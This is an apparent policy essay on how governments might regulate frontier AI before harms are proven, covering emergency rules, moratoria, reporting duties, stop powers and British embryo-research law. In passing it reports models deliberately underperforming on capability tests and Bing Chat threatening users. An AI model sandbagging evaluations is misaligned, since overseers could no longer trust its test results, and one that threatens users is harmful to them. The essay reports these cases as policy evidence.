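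A temporary rule can protect people while an agency works on a permanent one. OSHA may issue an emergency standard immediately if workers face grave danger, but it must replace the standard within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned all or part of five. In the last of these cases, OSHA had used long-term studies to estimate that six months of a lower asbestos limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court thought the projection too uncertain to justify skipping public comment. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the Covid-19 pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its standard requiring vaccination or testing at large employers.

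The mine safety agency has had more success, issuing five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's review in 2012 that nobody challenged in court. But an AI regulator would often have to rely on predicted deaths, as OSHA did in the asbestos case. Congress could make the regulator's emergency rules easier to defend by specifying what evidence is enough, such as a particular result in a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

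An agency that issues a rule first and takes comments later may also never answer them. In a random sample of 1,338 final rules, GAO found that agencies had issued 77 major rules without a proposal but invited comments on them. They never responded to the comments on 26 of these rules. An expiry date like OSHA's makes it harder to leave comments unanswered, because the agency has to finish a permanent rule or lose the temporary one.

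Scheduled reviews are meant to keep permanent rules from becoming outdated. OSHA has no general duty to review its standards, and most of the industry standards it adopted in the early 1970s have never changed. It tried to set or update exposure limits for more than 400 substances in a single rule, but in 1992 a court struck the rule down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels.

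EPA, by contrast, must review its standards for toxic air pollution at least every eight years. Even so, its rules for the coke industry were almost two decades old when it proposed updates in 2023, according to E&E News' *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback*. An AI rule would need review far more often, perhaps every year, and the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the date. If the rule expired, companies would have a reason to stall. Congress could instead write into the statute a stricter fallback that would take effect automatically, giving companies a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

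## Whether to act before the evidence is in

If an agency takes four years to make a rule and won't start until it has firm evidence of harm, the public is unprotected during the wait and the four years that follow. If the agency starts immediately, it has to write the rule when it knows least. The argument for learning first depends on three premises: early rules reflect poor knowledge, bad rules are hard to undo, and waiting does little harm. Musk wanted a regulator at once and never accepted the third premise.

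### The case for a learning period

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress to temporarily ban certain new AI rules at every level of government. He believes this approach has already worked in the United States. In the 1990s a Republican Congress and a Democratic president chose not to set up a federal internet bureau or solve every hypothetical problem before companies could do business online. By 2022 the digital economy produced about 10 per cent of American output and provided 8.9 million jobs.

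He worries that legislators who act early don't yet know what they are regulating. They introduced more than 900 AI bills across the country in the first three months of 2025, and many of the state bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently. A large company can hire lawyers to comply with fifty versions of a rule, but a start-up may not be able to afford them, so early rules could protect the biggest developers from competition. A pause would give officials time to find out which of the predicted harms were real. Meanwhile, courts and agencies would keep applying existing laws on deceptive business practices, discrimination and dangerous products.

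In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. One reason for the ban, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), was to give Congress time to develop a national framework, but the ban would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress used the time.

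### Testing the three premises

Thierer is right that officials know too little to write good rules about much of AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and that many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to assess. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. A rule based on standard tests would have missed this problem, because the models scored about as well on them as before.

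But poor knowledge is a reason to delay only some kinds of rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to delay the ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label.

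The premise that bad rules are hard to undo is true of some rules, such as the workplace standards from the early 1970s that have never changed. Other rules are easy to change. Colorado postponed its 2024 law on AI discrimination, one of Thierer's main examples of overreach, and President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day in office. A decision not to regulate can also be hard to undo. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and it has narrowed that protection significantly only once, although politicians in both parties have complained about it for years. Releasing a model can be even harder to reverse, because nobody can take back all the copies people have downloaded.

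Whether to wait for better evidence depends on the size of the risk and the cost of the rule. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI accident costing $1 trillion, and a rule would reduce that chance by a fifth. The rule would then prevent $200 million of expected damage a year. If it cost companies $50 million a year, the government should adopt it now. If it cost $10 billion a year, the risk would have to be 50 times as large to justify it, and waiting would make sense. Nobody has reliable figures for such a calculation, but it suggests that a government can act despite uncertainty if it favours cheap rules over expensive ones.

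Thierer would reply that existing law already deters the harm at no extra cost. That is true for many ordinary harms, but a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and no court award could make up for a very large disaster. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when one company built the model, another built the application and a third ran it.

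### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

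A technology becomes harder to control because people and businesses come to depend on it. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Collingridge also blamed competition between firms or countries, which can leave everyone trying to improve the same technology instead of looking for alternatives.

He did not conclude that governments should wait. Because predictions about technology are often wrong, he wanted decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He therefore distrusted large projects that take years to build and need a lot of capital, such as nuclear power stations and the Space Shuttle. Frontier AI shares some of these features, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and depends on specialised data centres.

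Collingridge's test also applies to laws. If a reporting duty proves useless, it has wasted some of the companies' time, but the government can drop it. A large licensing agency is harder to get rid of once companies have organised their work around it. A regulator can therefore act early and still limit the damage from its mistakes by starting with measures that are easy to reverse.

Learning from mistakes works only if society can survive the first one, and this limit of the approach matters for AI. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or how to give them influence.

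### Whether evidence arrives by itself

Waiting helps only if officials know more at the end of it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful policies, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. This is worse than Collingridge's version, in which the harms at least become clear eventually, because AI models change so quickly that evidence about one may be of little use in judging the next. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update early because their annual report couldn't keep up.

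The evidence that does arrive is also incomplete. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also often use more capable models internally than any the public can study.

A good safety record may not prove much. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart on its tenth flight in 1986, and Casper and colleagues believe those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights in a row are weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only a loss rate above about 28 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

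Industries have also demanded more evidence to delay regulation they disliked. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded biased research and then argued that the science was too unsettled to act on. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, knew from experience how companies could exploit this demand. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". That goes too far, since regulators often need proof and American courts require a good deal of it.

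Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, which argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They found its proposals vague and objected that five of the authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. Those five should have disclosed them, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

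In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, most of them from the earlier group, made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, and track the harms models cause once people are using them. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who can break a company's terms of service by trying to defeat a model's safeguards.

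By then the two groups agreed on most of what governments should do first, which was to adopt policies that produce evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence governments should need before imposing expensive rules against dangers nobody has yet observed. Thierer's proposal has a larger problem, because a ban on new AI rules could also block the reporting duties that would let officials find out whether he was right.

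### Reporting duties

A reporting duty requires companies to give the government information, whether they already have it or must produce it. Casper and colleagues list 15 policies for gathering evidence, most of which involve documents. Developers would register their largest models, assess the risks, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Officials would get the full documents, and the public would get a redacted version. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for governments to set up reporting by frontier developers, because researchers need the information.

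Without such a duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice from 2016 warning businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw could later help someone sue the company. In a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, a California court upheld damages against Ford partly because internal documents showed the company had known about the danger. If every developer must keep such records, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for writing its concerns down.

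A reporting requirement can fail if it covers only what a company already knows, because the company can then avoid reporting bad results by not testing. The law therefore has to also require testing. Reporting can also fail if the agency lacks the staff to read the reports or the power to act on them. The crash reports NHTSA collected led to recalls because the agency already had the power to pursue defects.

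Some companies object that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators that stricter rules were needed, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The cost to small companies is a fairer objection, but a high threshold for spending or computing would exempt most of them. A company included by mistake would only have to do some extra paperwork.

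### Temporary stop powers

A temporary stop power like the one in the FRONTIER Act suits the insight stage because officials can use it without a general safety standard. They only need to show that one product looks dangerous enough to justify a short delay.

The power is of little use if officials learn of the danger too late. To give the regulator notice, American drug law normally requires a company to apply to the FDA and wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people. The FDA can put the trial on hold during that time, but if it does nothing, the trial can begin. An AI law could set a similar waiting period for new models, which would give testers a fixed time to work without making every release wait for a slow official to approve it. The waiting period would have to come before a developer let the public download a model.

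Officials may also hesitate to use the power, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash. The law could require them to give written reasons whenever they receive a serious warning and decide not to act.

### Commitments tied to a capability

In a conditional commitment, a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and several companies' frameworks include such commitments.

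The wording of the condition for acting determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Weak tests make release more likely if a company must act only once tests show that a model is dangerous, but they make caution more likely if it must act unless tests rule the danger out. Several companies took the more cautious approach in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

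Even the cautious version depends on testers looking for the right abilities, and they may not think to test for a dangerous one. In some experiments, models have also deliberately done worse on tests than they could.

A voluntary commitment is weak because the company chooses the threshold for action, judges its own results and can rewrite the promise if a competitor pulls ahead. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. A law could specify what happens when the threshold is crossed and have an outside body run the tests. Legislators would still have to let that body add new dangers to those the law covers, or it would apply only to the ones they thought of.

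### Rules that expire

A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it addresses the worry that early mistakes will become permanent. Supporters have to defend the rule with evidence from a few years of use, and if they can't, it expires without anyone having to repeal it.

In practice, legislators may renew a temporary law without asking what they have learned. Thierer's two examples of successful learning periods are the ban on spaceflight passenger rules, which Congress has repeatedly extended, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a temporary limit on state and local taxes on internet access and online commerce that Congress made permanent in 2016. Making the limit permanent may have been good tax policy, but in both cases the industry got used to the arrangement and had a strong reason to lobby to keep it.

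A useful rule can also expire because the legislature fails to act in time. In July 2023 a federal programme that protected dangerous chemicals from terrorists lapsed after one senator blocked a quick renewal, although the House had voted almost unanimously to extend it. Companies that disliked an AI rule with an expiry date could end it just by delaying a vote. It would be safer to keep the rule in force until the regulator has published a review and the legislature has voted.

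### British embryo research, 1978 to 1991

Britain followed something close to the three-stage model with a different technology and ended up with a binding law. Verity Harding, who works on AI policy, draws on this history in a book about lessons for AI, according to TIME.

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF also let scientists study human embryos in the laboratory, which many people thought wrong. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its terms of reference, quoted in *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families*, covered "recent and potential developments", so it had to consider what scientists might do next. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions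 from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. The government never published that evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced the committee.

In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority with legal powers and a ban on research that kept embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament was hostile, and in February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research altogether. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* describes how scientists sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night, writing notes for friendly MPs, until the bill ran out of time. The account comes from a talk by Peter Braude, who organised some of that lobbying, but the vote itself shows how close the ban came.

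In March 1985 the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25, an archive catalogue, describes it as an interim measure. Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it. A minister told MPs that the council paid for it out of its own grant (Hansard, 1985). The authority inspected clinics and issued licences, although no law required a clinic to have one.

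The government consulted the public in December 1986, and 70 per cent of the responses supported a statutory authority like the one Warnock had proposed. In 1987 it published its plans but left MPs to choose between licensed embryo research and what amounted to a ban. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* noted that, judging by earlier votes, four in five MPs wanted to give embryos full human rights.

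By April 1990 opinion had changed, and the Commons voted for research by 364 to 193. Five days earlier, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital had announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid passing on a serious inherited disease. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, show that the threat of a strict law had helped prompt this work, which then helped defeat the law. Scientists had first shown in 1968 that such testing was possible in rabbits, but few had tried to develop it for people. Powell, who opposed embryo research but approved of this use, demanded evidence that anyone was working on it. Research picked up from 1986.

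The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the regulator it created began work in 1991. Parliament revised the law in 2008, and in June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was preparing evidence for another reform.

### Why Britain got a law, and what AI lacks

British scientists wanted regulation because they feared a ban. If Parliament had done nothing, someone could have introduced another bill like Powell's, so a licensing law offered them security. AI companies have less to fear from inaction. Congress has some bargaining power because they would like one federal law instead of many state laws, but they can keep releasing models while Congress debates.

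The 14-day limit gave the Act a clear boundary. People who disagreed about the moral status of an embryo could still agree on whether 14 days had passed, and an inspector could check a laboratory's records. AI has no equally good boundary, since computing thresholds are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The voluntary authority was also set up by institutions that mattered to the people it inspected. A scientist who ignored it risked losing the Medical Research Council's money, and a doctor risked a quarrel with the profession's college. AI companies pay for their own research and have no comparable professional body. People also knew that the British authority was temporary, because the government had been advised to replace it. The authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority in 1988. CAISI has no planned successor, and so far no law requires one.

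Britain could also take its time over IVF, passing the Act 12 years after Louise Brown's birth. IVF spread through a limited number of clinics that treated one patient at a time, and a mistake at one clinic did not spread to the others. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model to millions of people in a day.

Finally, the government gave MPs no option to leave things as they were. The bill contained two versions of the clause on research, one banning it and one allowing it under licence, and only one could take effect. If members of Congress can't agree on an AI bill, they can leave things as they are by keeping every bill in committee.
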